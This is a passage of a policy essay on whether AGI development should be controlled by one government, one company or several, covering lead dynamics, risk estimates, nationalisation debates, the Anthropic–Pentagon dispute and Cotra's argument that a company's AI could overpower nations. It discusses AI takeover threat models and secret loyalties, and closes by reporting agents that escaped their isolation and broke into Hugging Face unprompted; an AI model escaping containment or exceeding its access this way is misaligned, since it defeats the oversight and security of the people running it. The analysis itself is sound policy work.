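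The three factors strengthen each other. Exclusive access makes secret loyalties harder to find, because finding them may take AI about as capable as the suspect system. A loyal workforce would help a leader deny others access. But dividing AI development among several companies would not protect against all three equally. If five companies were competing, a president would need only one that was willing to sell an obedient workforce. Competition protects better against secret loyalties, because rivals could expose them, and against exclusive access, because rivals would build similar systems.

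### Why one project has more power than several

In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson describe three ways in which merging Western AGI projects would concentrate power. First, the merged project would have more resources than any of the original projects, and no competitors. Competitors have the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. They also have a reason to prove to customers that their systems serve the user and not the developer. Without competitors, the merged project would not lose customers to a more trustworthy one.

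Second, exclusive control would probably leave other people with less access to advanced AI. Competing companies sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project could keep its best systems for itself without losing business. Hadshar and Davidson think this would seriously weaken the rest of the world, because future systems could let people do far more with their lives than today's chatbots do. Everyone else would also find it harder to defend themselves against whoever had the better systems.

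Third, the project and the government would become more closely integrated. Hadshar and Davidson expect every AGI project to work with the US government, but there is only one president, and officials can pay closer attention to one project than to five. The project would gain access to government resources other than AI and become less independent of the government, so neither could easily restrain the other.

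A well-designed project could reduce these effects by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. It could also publish its capabilities and risk analyses, and a law could bar it from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold. A company in a competitive market has to sell its products to survive, whereas a single project would share its models only because a policy required it to, and somebody could reverse that policy. They also ask what would stop the project from ignoring these checks once it was very powerful.

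The reasoning behind premise 2 also supports a counterargument. If each company leader has an independent 10% chance of being willing to seize power, the chance that at least one of five is willing is 41%, compared with 10% for a single leader. If a sole controller who tried would succeed half the time, the overall risk from a single controller would be 5%. Five companies would be safer only if rivalry cut each willing leader's chance of success below about 10%.

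These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement, which is about whether rivalry makes a takeover much harder. Making it slightly harder would not be enough. Rivalry probably has a large effect when the rivals are close behind and watching, because four other companies and a government could all resist. It would do little if one company were far ahead. The 10% may also be too low for a sole controller, since a position with that much power would attract people who want power.

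People who worry about a single AGI project sometimes compare it to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which several wise characters refuse to take because they fear what it would do to them. The worry applies even to people with good intentions. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who are about as powerful as they are. A manager who lies to everybody eventually loses staff, customers or the job. Someone with absolute power wouldn't face such pressures, and we have little idea who would still behave well without them. Organisations are also at risk, because ambitious people would try to take over a project that might dominate the world, and its founders might not be able to keep them out.

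Even if a sole controller of AGI behaved well, everyone else would depend on its goodwill. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that you are unfree if another person could interfere in your life at will, even if they never do. On this view, the slave of a kind master is unfree, and the citizens of a benevolent sole controller of AGI would be in a similar position. Someone who cares only about how well people live could reply that safety and prosperity are worth this loss of freedom, and the reply is stronger if the alternative is a high risk of extinction. A single AGI project might still be the best option available, but its supporters would have to accept domination as one of its drawbacks.

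### How a short lead could become a decisive one

At the current pace, a lead of a few months doesn't give anyone this sort of power. If some measure of AI capability doubles every d months, a developer that is L months ahead has systems 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower's by that measure. If the doubling time is four months, a four-month lead makes the leader's systems twice as capable.

Now suppose that the leader's AI begins to do most AI research and makes progress eight times as fast, so that its capability doubles every half month. Assume also that the follower still reaches every level of capability, including the one at which progress speeds up, four months after the leader. The leader's capability doubles eight times in those four months, making it 2^8 = 256 times as capable as the follower.

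| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.59 | 7 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.71 | 23 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.84 | 76 |
| 4 | 256 | 1 | 256 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4 | 256 |

In the fourth month the follower's own progress speeds up, and the ratio stops growing. If that never happened, perhaps because the leader bought up the chips or interfered with the follower's research, the ratio would keep rising and would pass 30,000 after eight months, even though the race had been close.

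The example shows why people who expect an intelligence explosion worry about developers that seem almost level today. But some of its assumptions are doubtful, and the most doubtful is probably that the acceleration lasts. Eight doublings equal 32 months of progress at the old rate, and researchers may run out of easy improvements before getting that far. If the leader returned to its old pace after one month, the ratio would level off at about 7.

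Making progress eight times faster may also not be possible, because AI can speed up only the parts of research that it does. Suppose 10% of the work, such as waiting for large experiments to finish on a limited supply of chips, takes as long as before. AI would have to do the other 90% about 36 times faster to make the whole process eight times faster. If 12.5% or more of the work can't be sped up, no AI, however fast, could make the whole process eight times faster.

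The lead in time might also shrink as the leader's knowledge leaks to its followers. If the lead fell from four months to one, the factor at the faster pace would be only 4. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the leading labs are not secure enough to hold back a very powerful system for long, and he sees a good chance that the system or the techniques for building it would leak or be stolen (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Leaks would make lasting sole control less likely, but they might not spread power very widely. For example, if a foreign government stole the weights, only two groups would have the technology.

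Finally, a 256-fold lead on some measure of AI capability does not mean 256 times as much power. A government that wanted to replace its border guards with robots might need 18 months to design them and six months to build a factory. If AI did the design work 256 times faster, the whole project would be only about four times as fast, taking a little over six months instead of 24, and other people would have six months to notice the factory. Work that needs only computers, such as planning or writing software, would speed up far more.

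The same arithmetic is a problem for premise 4 of the case for one controller. A long lead is supposed to give a careful developer time to slow down, but during an intelligence explosion, a developer that did not slow down could turn the same lead into a decisive strategic advantage. Slowing down would mean giving up the chance to dominate everyone else, and there might be nobody who could make the developer do it.

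### How concentrated AI capabilities are now

No developer had a large public lead at the end of 2026. On the day Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's capabilities index and trailed it by three points on the Artificial Analysis index. Google leads the Arena ranking, so none of the three companies can dominate the other two.

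First place has also changed hands repeatedly. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had no clear equal for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in the Arena ranking in March 2024. Several companies have led the ranking since. If early leads helped companies extend them, OpenAI's lead should have grown during that year, but it didn't. However, AI did little AI research in 2023, so this is weaker evidence about a time when AI does most of it.

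Developers who publish their weights are not far behind either. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed a comparable model, o1. In cybersecurity, Epoch's staff put the lag in late 2026 at six or seven months. At the four-month doubling time used above, a seven-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 3.4. If progress became eight times faster and the lag stayed the same, the factor would be over 16,000. Today's small gap is therefore good evidence that nobody has exclusive access now, but weak evidence about what would happen in an intelligence explosion.

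Public scores could also understate the gap. They cover only released models, and a developer may have a stronger one that it has not released or sells only to selected customers, as OpenAI does with its security model. Scores also don't measure computing power, and weights are of limited use without the computers to run them. A citizens' group that downloads a good model can run a few copies, while the developer of a model that scores slightly higher might run a million.

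AI developers are more concentrated by country than by company. Most developers with the best models are American, so the US government could put pressure on nearly all of them at once. Competition between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would not prevent that. Rivalry with China would keep Washington from having a global monopoly, but it wouldn't protect Americans from their own government.

AI also can't yet replace the people whose cooperation rulers need. None of the six models Hong tested for Epoch met the standard for an employee, and running a tax authority is harder than working at a small research institute. Robots that could replace soldiers would need factories, chips and power supplies, which take time to build. So for now, officials and soldiers can still obstruct a ruler by refusing to cooperate.

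In an interview summarised by Zvi Mowshowitz, Christiano gave roughly a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. Mowshowitz thought such AI might or might not arrive within a year. An institution that needs two years to prepare therefore can't safely assume it has that long. Christiano's main concern was that people would lose control of such a system. If they kept control, the danger would come from whoever gave it orders.

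### Estimates of the risk

The most detailed recent estimates are in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a Forethought newsletter post by an author who uses the name nonplus on the forum LessWrong. The post estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

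Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and the head of a democratic government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders add up to only about 8%, mainly because a government can notice when one of its companies is gaining too much power and can intervene.

The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and is aligned. Someone who gives its arrival an 80% chance, and alignment a 50% chance if it arrives, would put the overall chance of this outcome at about 9%. The 23% could still be an underestimate for less extreme concentrations of power. It excludes rule by an elite of 200 people, for example, although the rest of humanity would have lost almost as much.

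These numbers are largely judgement. nonplus gives wide ranges around them and explains that they combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose mistakes in reasoning, but it adds no data, and small differences in the parts can greatly change the result. For example, if a seizure of power needs four steps and each has a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded, the overall chance is 24%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance for each step is 60% or 80%, but the overall chance is 13% at 60% and 41% at 80%.

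The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the percentages, because it rests on the checkable fact that governments, unlike companies, have armies, courts and police. That difference would matter less if a government depended on one company's AI for its defence, or if a company advanced so quickly that officials did not understand what it had built.

The estimates also don't show how much of the risk a centralised project would add. One of the two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies. If that is the main danger, there is a case for pooling Western resources to stay ahead, although Forethought doubts that pooling would help much because of how China would probably respond. The other route is a democratic leader working in partnership with a leading AI company, and a single national project would create that partnership by design.

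## Control by one government

People who want a single controller of AGI usually have a government in mind. A democratic government has authority that comes from voters, security services that can guard secrets, and institutions that have restrained rulers before. The main objection is that a government already has an army and a police force, so giving it AGI as well might leave nobody able to stop it.

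### The argument for state control

Citizens of a democracy can vote out a government that handles AGI badly, whereas a company's board is chosen by its shareholders. But only a government's own citizens have that vote. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so the other 96% would have no vote on what an American project did.

States can also vet staff, classify research and hunt for foreign spies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation report that found it may be impossible to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights without government help. A government can help protect a project without controlling it, though, and governments lose secrets too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviets tested a close copy in 1949.

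The most important premise is that democracy is the only tested way of restraining political power. Elections, courts, legislatures and newspapers have removed many leaders who wanted to stay in office. Companies have seldom governed people, and the best-known one that did, the East India Company, ruled much of India largely for the benefit of its shareholders until the British government took over in 1858, after a widespread rebellion.

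Democracies have restrained leaders in the past, but those leaders needed the cooperation of people who could refuse. That history is therefore weaker evidence of how well elections and courts would restrain a government with an obedient AI workforce. It is still better than the evidence on how well a company with such a workforce could be restrained.

### MacAskill's argument

The philosopher Will MacAskill makes a case for government leadership in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). He starts by noting that any AGI project must decide what to align its AI to. The most obvious approach is to give the project's governing board the final say, including over changes to the AI's written principles. The board would then control the AGI and the later systems the project builds.

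If a large enough intelligence explosion follows, the project soon has superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage. MacAskill thinks it might automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a rival system. The project would then be a world government in effect, though it could choose to hand power back, for example by publishing its model weights.

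MacAskill would rather have a government lead a project to build AGI than a company. He argues that a private AGI would by default be loyal to the chief executive or to the company's governance structure, and that a chief executive with AGI could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, the company's largest shareholders would hold power over the world. He also expects that a government would take over a successful private project anyway, hastily and without allies.

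He holds these conclusions weakly and doesn't claim that government leadership is best overall. He would prefer a coalition of democracies to control by one government, since the other members could resist if one of them became authoritarian.

MacAskill himself, like nonplus, thinks a company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world, because the company's government can step in. This counts in favour of a private project. No higher authority can restrain a government project in the same way, although other countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking components. Putting a government in charge may therefore make domination more likely, though less harmful.

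Governments could be much better than private projects at handling political power and still be the riskier choice if they are more likely to dominate the world. Suppose a private project has a 10% chance of dominating the world, and half of those cases end in autocracy, while a government project has a 30% chance, but only a fifth of those cases end in autocracy. The overall risk of autocracy is then 5% for the private project and 6% for the government one. These figures are invented, and small changes would reverse the order.

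MacAskill could reply that a private project wouldn't stay private for long. If so, the choice is between a government project that officials planned carefully and one they improvised, which makes his argument much stronger.

### The argument against state control

A government already commands the police and the army. If it also had sole control of AGI, its domestic opponents would have neither comparable force nor comparable expertise. American states have their own police and courts, and foreign countries have armies, so both can check the US government. They would be less able to do so if Washington's AI systems were far better than theirs. The claim that private developers are the last outside check on the US government is therefore weak today, but it would be strong if AI did most of a government's work.

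Secrecy helps a state protect AGI, but it also makes the project hard to supervise. Harry Truman learned the full story of the Manhattan Project only after he became president in April 1945, having been vice president for nearly three months. Most members of Congress had voted to fund it without knowing what it was.

After September 2001, the National Security Agency secretly monitored some Americans' international communications without warrants. The New York Times held the story for about a year at the government's request before publishing it in December 2005. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a later surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was watching them.

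Supporters of a state project can point out that the press exposed the programme and that Congress has committees to oversee secret work. With AGI, the delay before exposure might matter more. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would double twelve times in four years of secrecy, a 4,096-fold increase.

A democracy usually survives a bad leader because voters can replace them a few years later. A leader whose orders the AGI obeyed might be able to rig or cancel the next election, so a single bad result could be permanent. If each election had a 5% chance of choosing someone willing and able to do this, the chance of choosing at least one such leader in ten elections would be about 40%.

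The command of nuclear weapons is not a reassuring precedent. An American president can order their use without anyone else's consent. This has given presidents little domestic power, because they can't use nuclear weapons to audit an opponent or run a ministry, but they could use AGI for both. Congress could require officials from different branches of government to approve important uses of AGI. The main question would then be whether a president could get around that rule.

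### The nationalisation debate of 2026

The public debate in 2026 was mainly about who should own AI companies. Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the state should seize them and pay their owners nothing. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and considers its ownership a question of sovereignty. Outsiders can't see what happens inside the laboratories, he says, so they have to wonder whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud.

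He proposes using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The act is poorly suited to confiscation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes a less direct route. Under the act, the government could make companies accept defence contracts and could control the supply of essential materials. By monopolising computing power, it might stop anyone outside its own project from training a frontier model, without formally nationalising any company. People dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

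Seizure would also give the president control of the models. This is awkward for Ackerman, who complains that the AI industry is embedding itself in the "Security State". Public ownership gives the public control only if something prevents the executive from using the systems as it likes.

Taimur Baig, chief economist at the bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, made a more limited proposal in May. *Who should own AI?*, a reply in The Business Times, says they would nationalise parts of the industry. They compare AI with nuclear technology, which can generate electricity or destroy cities and which they say is under state control everywhere. They also fear that a few firms will turn economic power into political power. They think the public deserves a share of the profits because it paid for much of the early research and produced the data used to train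 the models.

The nuclear comparison supports regulation at least as well as state ownership, since private companies own most American nuclear power plants and a federal commission licenses them. Baig and Annett's other comparison, with central banks, may be more useful, because many central banks belong to the state but the law keeps ministers from setting interest rates.

The critic in The Business Times replies that a state can control access to uranium but not to software that people have already downloaded. This is a good objection to nationalising AI in general, but it is weaker for the newest models, whose developers don't release the weights. The critic concedes that the case for nationalisation is strongest for these models, but warns that state ownership would probably make AI slower to develop and less capable. People who think AI is advancing too fast might consider this an advantage.

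Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects every version of public ownership, from full nationalisation to small stakes. He argues that they all rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. In his view, competition lets people discover which ideas work, whereas under nationalisation officials would have to choose which firms and technical methods to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His case for competition doesn't settle whether faster innovation is safe. His warning about free speech is harder to dismiss, because a state that owned the main AI systems could influence what they told millions of people about politics.

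Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that a government project might have been a better way to build AGI, though he has not offered to transfer OpenAI to government control.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own 50% of the large AI companies, while OpenAI reportedly discussed a 5% government stake. Kalash explains that even a small stake creates a conflict of interest, because the government would be shareholder, customer and regulator at once. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% would be worth $62.5 billion, so a safety ruling that halved the company's value would cost the Treasury about $31 billion. Companies may offer shares for this reason, since giving up a little equity could cost them less than strict regulation. Kalash therefore wants a firm rule that public shareholding does not exempt a company from competition, liability or safety law, or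 entitle it to an automatic rescue if it fails.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic remove limits on the use of its Claude models. The dispute is the clearest test so far of whether a frontier developer can refuse a government's demands, though it wasn't about AGI.

According to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, then insisted in September 2025 on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose,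 according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On these accounts, the dispute was mainly about who had the right to decide how Claude could be used.

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His account is hard to reconcile with the petition.

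In February, Amodei said publicly that the department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the restrictions. Instead, on 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk, a label normally applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. They also ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures, and in it Judge Rita Lin called the government's evidence for them "slim".

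The department had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts:

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin pauses the ban | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
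| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Late November 2026 | Ruling in effect | Designation in effect; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by acting without first giving the company due process. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check" for punishing critics, the Daily Journal reported. In March she had said that if the chain of command was the concern, the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

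The D.C. Circuit judges were more worried about interfering with the military. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that in April they weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judges managing how the department obtained AI during a war. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks. The majority didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

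This reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, because the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress hadn't meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

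On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has overturned panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, contractors can't use Anthropic's products in their work for the department, although the September ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using them.

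### Can a company refuse the state, and should it?

Anthropic survived its refusal. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but it still raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest stock-market listing ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company that depended on military contracts might not have survived, and other developers now know how much business they could lose by refusing.

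The courts offered only partial protection. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the government "only had to win once". If it can use two laws and has an independent 50% chance of winning under each, it has a 75% chance of getting at least one designation. Lin's final ruling also came six months after the first measures. Neither court decided whether the government could force a company to supply a model without restrictions, because the department hadn't tried to do so.

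Anthropic's refusal also did not stop the military from using AI. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the February ban. The Pentagon even used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, which cites CNBC. A company can keep its own product out of a use it considers wrong, but it can't prevent that use while other companies sell similar systems.

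In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues against letting suppliers refuse. A company may criticise the government and decline its business, he writes, but the military faces uncertainty if a vendor it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. A commander can't plan around a system that might refuse an order in the middle of an operation. The president, unlike Amodei, was also elected.

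The weakness of this argument is that "lawful" often means whatever the executive's own lawyers have approved. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that the CIA could lawfully use waterboarding. Mass surveillance raises a similar problem, because much of the law was written when the government had too few analysts to read everything it could collect. A supplier that refuses such work makes the government find another supplier, argue its case in public or ask Congress for clearer authority.

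A company can refuse some uses of its model without being able to sabotage it, if it states its limits before the sale and gives up any ability to change the model afterwards without the customer's consent. The government would then know what it was buying and could go elsewhere. Under those conditions the right to refuse seems worth protecting, and excluding the company from unrelated business looks like an attempt to remove that right. According to Notice & Comment, a legal blog, the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but instead used a law it rarely invokes.

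The case for this right to refuse is much weaker if there is only one supplier. If a single company made the only AGI, its refusal would be a veto over national policy, and an elected government would have good reason to override it. If the government ran the only project, no company could refuse. Employees could still resign or disobey, but they would be government staff or contractors, probably with security clearances and limits on what they could tell the public.

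### Who could enforce safety rules on a government project?

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a US government AGI project safer if it happens, but takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. She announces four priorities but sets out only three: the project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, keep open the option of abandoning the race, and plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI. She then proposes seven safety features. The last column of this table covers who could insist on each one if the president objected.

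| Feature | Main proposal | Who could insist on it |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report regularly, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a listed dangerous capability appears | Whistleblowers, if they can reach Congress |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run; longer pauses need more senior approval | Staff, for perhaps an hour |
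| Board oversight | A civilian board of experts approves training and internal use of the largest models | Courts, if Congress has given the board legal powers |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors check the safety work, and a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe | Congress, through hearings and budgets |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists track rivals' progress and plan for crises | Probably nobody outside the executive |
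| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with AI treaties | Congress, by funding it separately |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how much authority AI has in research and how far it may speed research up | The board, if it keeps its independence |

The warning channel would imitate a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, that system cut the time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The geopolitics division would be separate from the teams building AGI, so that it would have no reason to exaggerate foreign progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious.

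For the automated research plan, Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on how much AI speeds up research. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

The board would be the strongest restraint. The technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, before training a large model, after its main training, before using it internally and before giving it more access. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a watertight case for very advanced models, so following the rules would probably mean long pauses. These would be hard to justify in a project meant to beat China.

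She suggests choosing the board the way the United States chooses the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. With five members, a supermajority of four would need at least one vote from outside the president's party. But if the president left the other two seats empty, three members of his party could approve anything unanimously. Congress could prevent this by requiring four votes even when seats are vacant.

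The president might also dismiss the people who are supposed to supervise him. In January 2025, Trump removed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies. A judge later found this unlawful but didn't reinstate them. In June 2025, he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose binding powers are perhaps the closest model for the board that Hastings-Woodhouse wants.

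Her seven features would therefore work better against accidents than against abuse by the president. If engineers noticed a dangerous model and the president wanted to know about it, the reports, pauses and safety cases could help. She also wants plans for responding to a coup attempt by people inside the project, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. But the president commands the military, so those plans would be of little use if he were behind the coup. Hastings-Woodhouse says the risks of concentrated power are beyond the scope of her proposals.

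A president who ignored the board could still face judges with life tenure, members of Congress whom he can't dismiss, and staff who refuse to run the system. Judges can act only if someone brings a case, and the D.C. Circuit's rulings on Anthropic suggest some would defer to the president on a military project. Congress controls the budget, but overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both houses. The staff could act fastest, but the project would need fewer of them as AI took over their work.

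## Control by one company

People who favour private control of AGI think a company would be a safer owner than a state because it has no army. Their opponents are more worried that a company with sole control could make decisions for everybody and nobody could vote it out.

### Whom a company answers to

The directors of an American company answer mainly to its shareholders, who elect them and can sue them. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must also consider the people the company affects. But both are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue over a failure to do so. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone who lost her livelihood to Anthropic's AI couldn't sue over this duty unless she also owned enough shares in the company. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor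 at Cornell University, thinks the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

In The Indian Express, Sharma and Monalisa point out that citizens can vote a government out and challenge its laws, but can't see how a frontier developer makes its decisions. They object that the public has to rely on employees such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives".

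Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* gives a small example of a company making rules for others. Anthropic had a policy that allowed its AI to give worse answers to people who seemed to be training competing models, without telling them. It changed the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski thinks the company's mistake was to assume that the decision was its to make. But the researchers could also have switched to OpenAI or Google, and a company with no competitors might have ignored them.

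A company's board is supposed to restrain the chief executive, but it can do so only if it knows what the executive is doing and the staff follow the board's orders. An executive who controlled the strongest AI could use it to write the reports the directors read and to find ways to replace directors who objected. If AI did most of the company's work, the executive could ignore a dismissal, because there would be few employees to side with the board.

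### What holds a company back

The case for private control starts from how weak a company is. A government can send police to the company's offices, cut off the electricity to its data centres, tax it or, in an emergency, seize it. Customers can leave, and people the company has harmed can sue. People can sue a government too, but the government's own officials then have to carry out the judgment.

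These limits would weaken as AI improved. A company whose AI could design drugs and run factories wouldn't need to sell access to the AI, because it could enter those businesses itself. Seizure works only while officials have more force than the company and know what to seize.

Tim Worstall, writing for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, prefers private control because he wants any vast new powers that AI creates to go to people motivated by money. He argues that someone who wants a sports car or a second yacht eventually has enough and leaves everyone else alone, but someone who wants to run other people's lives never stops. He quotes C. S. Lewis, who thought it might be better to live under robber barons than under "omnipotent moral busybodies".

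The Bengal famine of 1770 is some evidence against Worstall's argument. The East India Company kept collecting land tax while huge numbers of people starved, so a ruler interested only in money can be terrible. The argument also doesn't fit the people who run AI companies very well. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and the special share that gives them their voting majority pays them nothing. The company's filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. By Worstall's standard, founders who want to help humanity might be more worrying than founders who want to get rich.

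### Cotra's argument

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how a company might escape the limits on its power. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Her argument has five steps:

1. People will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Developers already use AI to find software flaws before attackers do, and armies may come to depend on it completely.
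2. Today the leading companies are only a few months apart, and their models are fairly interchangeable.
3. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months can become a huge lead in capability.
4. Neither human institutions nor rival AI systems could then defend anyone against the leader's AI. People might have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude.
5. The leading company could supply the police and the army with AI that obeyed its chief executive instead of the chain of command. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

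The argument depends heavily on the growing lead in step 3. Leaks or bottlenecks could keep that lead much smaller. Cotra makes her conclusion conditional on fast progress.

A government might also prevent some of what she fears in step 5 by refusing to buy from a single supplier or by insisting on inspecting what it buys. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon objected even to limits the company had stated openly, but officials can't object to a loyalty they don't know about. Physical weapons would be hard to build secretly because other people might notice the factories, but a cyberweapon needs only computers.

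Cotra doesn't want to rely on keeping several companies level with each other, because that would be hard to arrange and a closer race would leave less time for safety work. She is more interested in two legal requirements. A company would have to sell any model it uses internally to anyone who wanted it. It would also have to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this.

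The sales requirement could make misuse easier, and it would leave the company with far more computing power than most of its customers. Requiring models to obey the law seems more useful against a takeover. But Cotra acknowledges that a third party would have to verify that the company meets both requirements.

A common reply is that the state would notice and intervene, as MacAskill and nonplus both argue. In his Forethought note, MacAskill adds that threatening to take over the company might be enough. Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay, predicts partial or full nationalisation, with the executive branch controlling model releases and what AI companies align their models to. That would make rule by a company less likely, but a government would control AGI instead.

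The reply also assumes that officials would notice in time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was slow to notice what its own AI was doing.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. Many got around these restrictions, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

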